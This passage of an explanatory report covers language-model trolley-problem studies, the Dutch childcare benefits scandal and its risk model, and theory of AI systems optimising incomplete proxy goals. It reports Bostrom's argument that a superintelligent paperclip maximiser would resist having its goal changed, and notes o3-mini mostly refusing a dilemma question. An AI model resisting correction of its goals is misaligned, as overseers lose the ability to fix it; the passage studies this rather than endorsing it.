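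GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on the ordinary question may show only a habit of saying yes. When Himmelreich asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, so that "yes" meant leaving the five to die, the model still answered yes 91% of the time. With identical wording, the same version of GPT-4o favoured pulling the lever in 30% of answers on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model.

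In the switch case, the results contradict the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, since all four models nearly always pulled the lever once the wording was clear. The footbridge results give the idea some support. When the question described the accident, only the two reasoning models ever chose to push. But o3-mini's rate of pushing fell from 71% to 2% under the original wording, mostly because it refused to answer.

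Himmelreich's description of the models' behaviour as a utilitarian "default" is too strong if it refers to the moral theory, because most humans also pull the lever by default. A consistent utilitarian would push the stranger however the question was phrased, and none of these models did.

### Newer models

The four OpenAI model versions Himmelreich tested came out between July 2024 and April 2025, so they are all outdated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) compared five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times with its reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at its minimum. It also had to name the ethical theory behind each answer.

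All five models pulled the lever and labeled their reasoning utilitarian. On the footbridge, only Gemini 3 Flash pushed the stranger, and it rated its confidence five out of five. The other four did not push him and labeled their reasoning deontological. Gemini used the utilitarian label most often, for about 59% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 favored deontological labels.

In the less famous loop case, the side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if the body of the one person on the side track did not stop it. That person is a means to the rescue, like the stranger on the footbridge, but nobody has to push anyone. Without reasoning, DeepSeek and Qwen accepted the sacrifice in the loop case and rejected it on the footbridge. DeepSeek had explained its footbridge verdict by saying that using a person merely as a means is wrong whatever the consequences,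 a principle that would normally rule out the loop as well. Like humans, the model may have learned which verdict people usually give in each case and which principle they usually cite for it, without applying that principle to other cases.

Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts, and between 9% and 19% of the theories it named. Madur found no general shift towards utilitarianism. DeepSeek's share of utilitarian labels rose from 43% to 48%, but this could be chance. The test used light reasoning settings, and Claude's reasoning averaged only 33 tokens, or a sentence or two, so the results do not show what long reasoning would do.

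There is also no strong theoretical reason to expect smarter models to become utilitarian. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) discusses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It quotes the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be "before it started feeding the hungry". Some philosophers think moral truths exist and that a sufficiently rational mind would discover and follow them. Even if they are right, the models would become utilitarian only if utilitarianism were true.

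Madur wrote the scenarios alone and did not have ethicists check them. The famous scenarios are almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model may be repeating textbook answers. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Himmelreich's experience with GPT-4o is a good reason not to assume that the newer ones behave the same way.

### When several copies confer

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work on a task together, and a group may judge differently from a single copy. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and each copy gave a private rating at the end.

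Every model became more accepting of direct, personal harm, such as pushing someone, when it was in a group. Across all six models, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of about 1.8. The factor was about 5 for Google's Gemma 3 and about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 showed a reliable change only in groups of three. The models' ratings did not change significantly for impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch.

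Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people pay more attention to consequences. The models' reasons, which Keshmirian and colleagues looked for using the Oxford scale, were more varied. Five of the six models became significantly more willing to accept instrumental harm. For impartial beneficence, the paper's text reports an overall increase, but its results for individual models show three significant decreases and no significant increases. If the individual results are right, most of these groups became more willing to sacrifice people but no more impartial toward strangers, so "more utilitarian" is at best a partly accurate description of them.

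All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the practical lesson probably matters more than the exact figures. A hospital that tested one copy of a model and then installed a team of three would not have tested the system it was using.

### Exchange rates between lives

Trolley problems usually treat the potential victims as interchangeable. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models value lives in different countries equally, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

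GPT-4o never stated that figure. The researchers inferred it from a large number of choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another. The model had to answer A or B, and they asked each question in both orders. From how often it preferred outcome x to outcome y, they estimated a utility for every outcome with this formula:

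P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. As the gap between them grows relative to the variation, the model more reliably picks the outcome with the higher average.

For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

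U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the pair of numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life has a utility of ln(1) + 2.3 = 2.3. Ten American lives have a utility of ln(10) + 0, which is also about 2.3, so the rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life.

"Utility" here means only a consistent ranking of outcomes, so a machine that wanted only more goats in Texas could have a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, but that does not make them more utilitarian. The exchange rates are evidence that GPT-4o was not utilitarian, because they conflict with impartiality. Differences in age or health could justify a small departure from one to one, since some people have more good years left to lose,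 but nothing like ten to one. In another test, the researchers compared people by quality-adjusted life years, a unit that already accounts for length and quality of life, and GPT-4o still valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The curve's logarithmic shape is also odd for a utilitarian. Someone who adds up wellbeing would count saving 2,000 similar people instead of 1,000 as a gain of 1,000 lives, and saving two instead of one as a gain of one life. On a logarithmic curve, the two gains are equal because each doubles the number saved. But the curve may partly reflect how easily the model distinguishes two numbers, since the method infers utility from how reliably the model chooses one option over another.

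Critics have mainly objected to the forced choice. Someone who values two lives equally cannot say so when the only permitted answers are A and B, and a slight, meaningless leaning can then look like a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made this point in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). When they allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o mostly chose it. Another weakness is that the question called the options "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model preferred. A reader could think it asks which piece of news is better rather than whom to save.

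Mazeika and colleagues reply in effect that the bias is hidden, since GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked outright, yet its choices form a consistent pattern. That pattern needs an explanation, and it would matter if a model were ranking aid requests without a neutral option. But GPT-4o's answers on the switch case went from 14% to 100% when the wording changed. The ten-to-one figure is best read as the result of one way of asking an outdated model, not as a trade-off the model would make in practice.

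### Whether a utilitarian model changes its users

In the 12-country study, participants moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice even though they trusted it less than a human's, especially when the advice was rule-based. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found a similar result with everyday dilemmas. Participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy but found language models equally persuasive. Models that gave good reasons were no more persuasive than models that gave none, although absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive.

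The type of advice may matter more than its source. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff tested nine sacrificial dilemmas and found that deontological advice shifted people's choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Advice from AI and from humans had about the same influence.

Those experiments used short pieces of advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. The 124 participants in the first experiment judged all the dilemmas alone, judged them again a week later while talking to one of the chatbots, and judged them alone once more two weeks after that. They averaged about 49 exchanges each with the chatbot.

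To separate the two moral tendencies, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a large benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other half, the benefit is too small, so both theories reject the act. If R1 is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is large, and R2 is the share when it is small, the scores are

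utilitarian = R2 − R1

deontological = R1 / (1 − utilitarian)

A woman who rejects 50% of harmful acts with large benefits and 90% of those with small ones scores 0.4 on the utilitarian measure and 0.83 on the deontological one. If she later rejects only 30% of the acts with large benefits, her scores become 0.6 and 0.75. A callous person who approves of every harmful act scores zero on both measures but would look utilitarian on a simple trolley test. The method therefore answers part of Kahane's objection, but it doesn't measure impartial beneficence.

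Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart on the deontological score and 0.98 apart on the utilitarian score, which are large effects for a single session. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, and only the deontological gap had shrunk significantly.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments, but the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they decided with the chatbot and stuck to it. A fairer test would have used new dilemmas at the end.

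The second experiment went beyond the dilemmas by asking 274 Americans, including a control group with no chatbot, about 11 policies that the conversations had not covered. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological tendency, which was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The policies included abortion rights, assisted dying, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty, and hardly anyone in American politics opposes all of those. The researchers think the chatbot had made people more reluctant to approve any change that might involve doing wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect on policy views, perhaps because people who agree that only results matter can still disagree about what the results will be.

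Users of the rule-based chatbot became warier of policies that might save lives as well as of policies that would take them, so such a chatbot is not necessarily the safe choice. The length of the conversations may explain the conflict with Wolff's finding on utilitarian advice, since a paragraph of advice is much easier to dismiss than 49 exchanges. Ordinary chatbots do not spend a whole session arguing for one theory, but they talk to far more people than any philosopher does, and over months.

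### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models to follow a single moral theory. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to spread its confidence across different ethical views "rather than adopting a fixed framework", and to take moral intuitions seriously even when no theory explains them. Anthropic also tells Claude to suspect its own reasoning if the conclusion conflicts badly with values most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying. This would give Claude reason to suspect a utilitarian argument for pushing the stranger.

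The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these prohibitions against possible benefits. They limit only what Claude does, and do not give it the goal of preventing attacks with such weapons by any means available. Read literally, they work as deontological constraints, because Claude may not assist one attack to stop two others.

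OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, deals mostly with whose instructions a model should follow and when it should refuse. On contested moral questions, a model should normally explain the main views fairly instead of promoting one, though it need not pretend to be neutral about something like slavery. Models may consider OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when interpreting their instructions, but the Spec forbids them to act directly for humanity's benefit unless someone tells them to. A model would break the rules if it deceived its user to try to save five strangers.

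These documents describe what the companies want, which training does not always produce. They still contradict the popular picture of a machine built to calculate the greatest good and act on the answer. A utilitarian could support both documents, because most utilitarians advise people to follow ordinary rules instead of calculating, since they might miscalculate. A person's miscalculation usually harms a few others, but a model can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations at once.

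## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: automated efficiency without mercy

Systems other than chatbots can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. For years the Dutch tax office made families repay all their childcare benefit over small errors, and it treated many of the parents as fraudsters. The case involved a risk-scoring algorithm, so people often cite it as a warning about AI. It is a real-world test of Pope Leo's warning about leaving decisions to systems without mercy.

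### An office meant to run like a machine

The childcare allowance, which began in 2005, covers part of what parents spend on childcare. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax office's Benefits department pays the allowance in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. Families on low incomes receive the most, so they also have the most to repay if the department reclaims the allowance.

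In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the House of Representatives' inquiry into the scandal, summarises the cabinet's reasoning: the department had so many benefits to pay that it should operate "like a machine", and exceptions would get in the way. Parliament considered adding a clause, then passed the law without one.

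Until 2011 the department's computers were so inadequate that staff could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. Honest parents could build up large debts before anyone told them about a mistake, and fraud was easy. In spring 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The fraud didn't involve childcare benefits, but it led ministers to demand a harder line on benefits in general.

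The government had also told the tax office to save money by becoming more efficient. In 2013 the Benefits department was promised €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Managers ran the department on that basis until 2019, which gave them a financial reason to find errors but no comparable reason to find out how repayment demands affected families.

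### The risk model

The department chose which applications to check using a model that learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes it as scoring applications "according to the risk of inaccuracy". Its several dozen indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Dutch journalists reported in 2021 that a low income also raised the score. Staff checked the selected applications by hand and could ask the parents for more documents.

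A high score meant that an application resembled earlier ones that contained errors, but errors were at best a proxy for fraud. The allowance had many conditions, and someone who struggled with official Dutch would presumably make more mistakes without being any less honest.

NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that in July 2020, after an investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority called the tax office's processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". The tax office should have deleted those records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people. Officials had used the records to assess claims, look for organised fraud and score risk. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the authority found that the records were not needed for any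 of these purposes.

The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A lawyer at Pinsent Masons doubted that the fine meant much, since taxpayers would fund it and the money would return to the government's budget. The tax office says it stopped using the data in the risk model in October 2018.

### One error, full repayment

Most of the damage came from how officials responded to errors. If a parent had underpaid the personal contribution, or a signature was missing, the department could set the allowance for the whole year at zero and demand all of it back. A mother who received €9,000 and underpaid her own share by €200 would then owe the state the full €9,000, which she had already spent on childcare.

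The law did not require this. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, who said the department could lower the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits. He called the strict approach merely "arguable". The department chose that approach anyway because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters. The Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, let the practice stand until October 2019, although its own advisers had once asked for a hardship clause.

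The court's approval made the rule hard to change. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, at first wanted parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After a court ruling in December 2012, officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option left. Two years later tax officials themselves proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but the Ministry of Social Affairs did not want to change the law, and nobody pursued the proposal further.

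Parents who couldn't repay could ask for a repayment plan they could afford. Officials rejected about two thirds of these requests, citing malice or gross negligence, often because a parent had reported late that the childcare had ended. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. If they fell behind, the tax office could seize their cars or force them to sell their homes.

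Some parents had made no error. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to catch people who organised large-scale fraud, and the team investigated whole childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the tax office stopped the allowances of the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before looking at any individual family. Officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong.

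The head of the tax office, Peter Veld, testified that parents were supposed to be able to get wrong decisions corrected. In practice, the letters were unclear, objections took far too long, and the people who handled them were not independent of whoever had made the first decision. The Benefits department (Toeslagen) now admits on its web page *Compensation scheme* that it "assumed from the start" that these parents were probably not entitled to the money.

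### What happened to the families

Many of the parents spent years in poverty, and some marriages broke up under the strain. More than 1,600 children from affected families went into care, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). In February 2024, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck were still trying to get their children back from foster care, as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported.

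It is uncertain how many of those children would have stayed at home without the scandal. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the tax office's demands had made removal more likely. But such a comparison can miss individual cases, and the government accepts some responsibility. Its September 2026 letter to parliament, 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes government interventions piling up on these families, beginning with the wrongful repayment demands.

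### How much the algorithm did

The model picked applications for a manual check, but politicians left out the hardship clause, officials chose full repayment and stopped the benefits of whole groups, and judges upheld the repayment rule. None of this required software, and the department adopted the repayment rule years before the crackdown of 2013. Under a milder rule, a parent whom the model wrongly picked would have lost some time finding receipts. The inquiry's evidence therefore doesn't support press accounts that blame the software for everything, such as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024), which attributes the situation to "the implementation of an algorithm".

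The model still made things worse. It directed people without Dutch citizenship towards a procedure that could ruin them, and better computers let the department check far more applications. The inquiry concentrated on ministers and officials, but parliament had left risk profiles that used nationality outside the committee's remit, so this focus does not show that the model mattered little.

Discrimination also occurred outside the model. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. The instructions came to light in connection with a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the authority fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million (DutchNews, 2022).

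The inquiry committee concluded in December 2020 that parents "never had a chance", and blamed the judiciary and parliament as well as the government. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021 to take responsibility, but Rutte won the election two months later and remained prime minister. A second inquiry reported in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens", in the words of the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

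Several ministers testified that they had not known how the department treated parents. Two ministries and a court left nobody responsible for the decisions. Weizenbaum had feared that computers would cause this, but they played only a small part here.

### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion of a planned €11.3 billion on putting things right, according to the government's answers to parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400 before any claim for further damage.

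Compensation has been slow. Courts had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but will probably fail, and each year of delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

Parents who claim further damage can fill in an online form and expect an offer within about a month. They can also tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five choose the foundation, though both routes work from the same principles. Some may hope for more money that way, but after years in which no official would listen, many probably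 want somebody to hear what happened.

The children's claims are only beginning. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. A week later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

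In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that the state had recognised them as victims because they supposedly never received a letter warning that their allowance would stop. Records of such letters existed, but politicians blocked their use, apparently for fear of seeming to mistreat parents again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the story but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

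At €30,000 each, those payments come to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government does not plan to reclaim the money and that the mistake delayed help for real victims. Giving a family €30,000 by mistake is a much smaller wrong than driving one into poverty, but in both cases officials applied a presumption to a whole group to avoid judging people one at a time.

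### Whether the rule was utilitarian

An invented example shows how far the department's measure of success was from a utilitarian's. Suppose an agency reclaims €10,000 from each of 1,000 families, and 900 of them are innocent. Each innocent family also suffers further harm worth €20,000, such as illness or the loss of a home. The agency records a gain of €10 million. In the social sum, the families' €10 million loss cancels out the treasury's €10 million gain, which leaves the further harm:

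900 × €20,000 = €18 million lost

Now suppose the agency could investigate every family first, at €1,000 each, and always reach the right answer. It would spend €1 million and recover €1 million from the 100 guilty families.

| Policy | Agency's accounts | Social sum |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaim from everyone | +€10 million | −€18 million |
| Investigate first | 0 | −€1 million |

An agency that looks only at its own accounts would reclaim from everyone, whereas a utilitarian would investigate first. Investigating first is better even if most of the families aren't innocent. If only 200 were, as in the officials' 80/20 guess, reclaiming from everyone would still lose €4 million.

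The sum leaves out the possibility that harsh enforcement deters fraud. Assuming that careful investigation deterred nobody, that benefit would have to be worth more than €17 million to reverse the ranking. Preventing €17 million of fraud would not be enough in itself, because fraud also mostly moves money from some people to others. The benefit would have to come from things like public support for the welfare system. The sum also leaves out harm to the guilty families, lost trust in the state, and the fact that €10,000 matters far more to a poor family than to a treasury. Including these would strengthen the case against the agency's approach.

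The actual policy was a bad deal even for the treasury. The planned cost of redress is about 450 times the €25 million that the department had to earn back each year.

The label "utilitarian" fits one part of the story, because utilitarianism can permit accepting harm to the 20% to catch the 80%. But a utilitarian would have to measure that harm first, and nobody measured it. In 2015 senior officials noted that politicians ought to hear about this "dilemma". The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared.

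Someone who believes in rights would object even if the sum came out positive. If deterrence were worth €30 million, reclaiming from everyone would produce a net gain of €12 million, but an innocent family could still say that the state had punished it, without a hearing, for what other people did. One Dutch project went further and used harm to parents as a means to its goal, as with the stranger on the footbridge. It aimed to force poorly performing childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents whose paperwork contained errors, so that the agencies would lose their income.

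Any system of fraud control will sometimes harm innocent people, and so will any court, so a right never to suffer from an official's mistake would rule out both. A right to a fair procedure is easier to defend. It means that people learn what they are accused of, can answer it, and face a penalty in proportion to what they did. The inquiry committee argued mainly in terms of fair procedure, and the Dutch parents had almost none of these protections.

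### The case for automation

The Benefits department serves more than six million households. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025), the junior finance minister, put the year's payments at about €22 billion across 8.3 million benefits in a letter to parliament, with more than 99.9% arriving on time each month. Spending half an hour a year on each benefit would take about 2,500 full-time officials. Families who need the money for rent would not be better off waiting for an official, however kind, to reach their file. Payments that arrive on time can still be wrong, but good software can also help with that by catching a mistake in the first month instead of the fifth year.

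Human officials are not reliably fair either. For a study published in 2017, Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink sent enquiries to all German welfare offices and varied details such as the sender's apparent origin. People with foreign names got replies about as often as people with German names, but the replies were significantly less helpful. An applicant who received one could not have known that others got better answers. Bias in a model is easier to detect, because an auditor can run the same application through the model twice and change only the nationality.

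Direct comparisons of people and algorithms have given mixed results. In a simulation of bail decisions in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people than judges did, and could also have reduced racial disparities. In child welfare, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the racial disparity that an algorithm would have produced alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9 percentage points, compared with 20 if the workers had always followed the algorithm.

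### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for its welfare office, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for a human to investigate. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal where people come from. They also chose a type of model that let staff trace each score to particular characteristics.

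Tests on past cases showed that the first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other facts about people's lives differ between groups. The team changed how much different past cases counted in training, and the gap shrank.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam abandoned it that November, after spending about half a million euros, and went back to relying on its caseworkers.

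One pilot in one city cannot show that a fair model is impossible, and a correction based on past applicants may not have suited the new ones. Unlike the tax office, the city tested for bias before anyone's income depended on the result, and it stopped when the test went badly. A wrong flag would also have done an applicant much less harm than in the childcare scandal, since it led to an investigation rather than a demand to repay a year's benefits.

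The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from early on. Some of its members objected to the whole idea of scoring people who ask for help as potential cheats, so correcting the system's bias would not have resolved their objection.

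## An AI system given an incomplete goal

The Dutch Benefits department counted the money it reclaimed but not the harm to families. Some AI researchers fear the same mistake on a far larger scale. If people build a machine much better than they are at getting results, and its goal leaves out something they care about, the machine may sacrifice that thing completely. People can check this version of the worry step by step, partly with mathematics.

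### Paperclips and boredom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It isn't hostile to people, but they take up material and room it could use to make paperclips.

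Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent machine would keep its goal of making paperclips, however silly that goal seems to us, because it would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had. Giving up paperclips would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would resist. He compared it to a true friend, who doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you. A badly designed machine would therefore be very hard to correct, though the same stability would make a well-designed one trustworthy.

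Bostrom also described a less absurd failure, much closer to *Brave New World* than to a planet turned into paperclips. It is a "false utopia" that looks desirable at first but "in which things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost".

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future could go badly even if an AI's goal left out only a small part of what humans value. He imagined a mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom. It would try different experiences until it no longer expected to find a better one, then repeat the best one forever. Humans seek novelty even when they already have something good, but Yudkowsky thinks this is a quirk of how we evolved, which other minds need not share.

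Yudkowsky gave two more examples. A mind that valued the feeling of love or discovery, but not actual love or discovery, would become its own experience machine. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he said he did not know whether that was possible. He claimed that more than one omission could be fatal, not that every omission would be.

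A hedonist would not mind the repetition if the experience were blissful. Critics also replied that more curious rivals would outcompete a mind incapable of boredom. That may be true if such a mind has rivals, but competition can also destroy things humans value.

### The variables a goal leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the point more generally. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) argues that a system whose goal depends on only some of the things that can vary will often push the others to extreme values, which could be very bad if people care about any of them. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

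A driverless taxi told only to reach the airport as soon as possible corners as hard as its tyres allow, because cornering gently takes longer and its goal doesn't include keeping passengers from feeling sick. *Edge instantiation* gives a stranger example, in which a system that maximises the number of smiles makes each smile as small as possible. Smaller smiles use less material, so the system can make more of them.

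Russell's qualification "often" matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that a system may not need extremes if its goal requires only ordinary values. A factory told to make 100 widgets a day can do so in the usual way, although a machine designed to make certain of 100 might still take drastic precautions. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. A system that is unsure how the world works has a reason to avoid drastic changes, since they might damage its goal. But this caution protects the things people care about only as a side effect, and the protection weakens as the system learns more.

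### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark into a theorem. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. The world has L features that a human cares about, such as health and friendship, and more of each is better.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum.
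3. The human can change the world only through a robot.
4. The robot's goal counts only J of the features, where J is smaller than L. This goal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the human really wants.
5. The robot keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher.

It follows that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If some friendship were left, the robot could give up a little of it and use the time or money to increase something the proxy does count. The proxy would go up, so the state would not be final.

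To show that the human ends up worse off, the main theorem adds the condition that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. When this holds, the robot eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level, provided that at least one feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The condition holds in many cases of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. The result doesn't depend on which features the proxy includes or how the robot increases it.

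Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of these four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

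Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 16, and none of them can fall below zero. As the system shifts effort towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with 5 units of each of the four. It then falls to about 14.1, with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or wellbeing. Someone who checked the results when the total was 20 would have judged the system a success.

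In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem proves less than it appears to and applies in fewer cases. The result depends on how far the features missing from the goal can fall. In one of his examples, a world has 2 units each of happiness and beauty, and a system maximises happiness alone. Beauty drops to zero but happiness rises to about 4.25, so the total increases slightly even though the theorem's condition holds. The condition also excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get, although a proxy can plainly do harm in a world with such a limit.

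Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and any possible world in which it hit that minimum would be worse than today's. If that is true, a system that fully maximises the proxy leaves people worse off than if they had never switched it on. This result is about the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

### How much depends on the way values combine

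Suppose a community has ten units of effort to divide between measured output, E, and companionship, C, which nobody measures. It now spends five on each. A system told to maximise output chooses E = 10 and C = 0. Whether that is a disaster depends on how E and C combine to make a good life.

| True value | Before (5 and 5) | After (10 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| E + C | 10 | 10 |
| √E + √C | 4.47 | 3.16 |
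| E × C | 25 | 0 |

If true value is the sum of the two goods, nothing is lost, because one unit of output makes up for one unit of companionship. If it is the sum of their square roots, value falls by 29%, because each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The last remaining hour with friends is then worth far more than a tenth hour of work. If it is the product, value falls to zero, because each good is worthless without the other. Neth's condition holds in the second and third rows of the table but not in the first.

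A guaranteed minimum helps a good deal. If the community requires at least one unit of companionship, the system chooses 9 and 1. The square-root value is then 4, which recovers nearly two thirds of the loss, and the product is 9. This is a reason to set firm limits even on things nobody can measure well, as a law on working hours does.

Growth can also help, since a powerful system might raise total effort above the example's ten units. If it doubled the total to 20 and put everything into output, the square-root value would be √20, or 4.47 again, and any further growth would leave the community better off than at the start. With multiplication, no amount of growth would help. Marc Andreessen's confidence that abundance will make up for what machines take away therefore depends on something like the first two rows, and Yudkowsky's fear about boredom depends on something like the third.

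Money can probably make up for having less of something people value, though rarely for losing it entirely. People trade an evening with friends for overtime pay, but few would give up all company, whatever the salary. The argument is therefore most convincing when something important would be lost completely, which a maximiser tends to cause.

### Why the machine need not be cold or utilitarian

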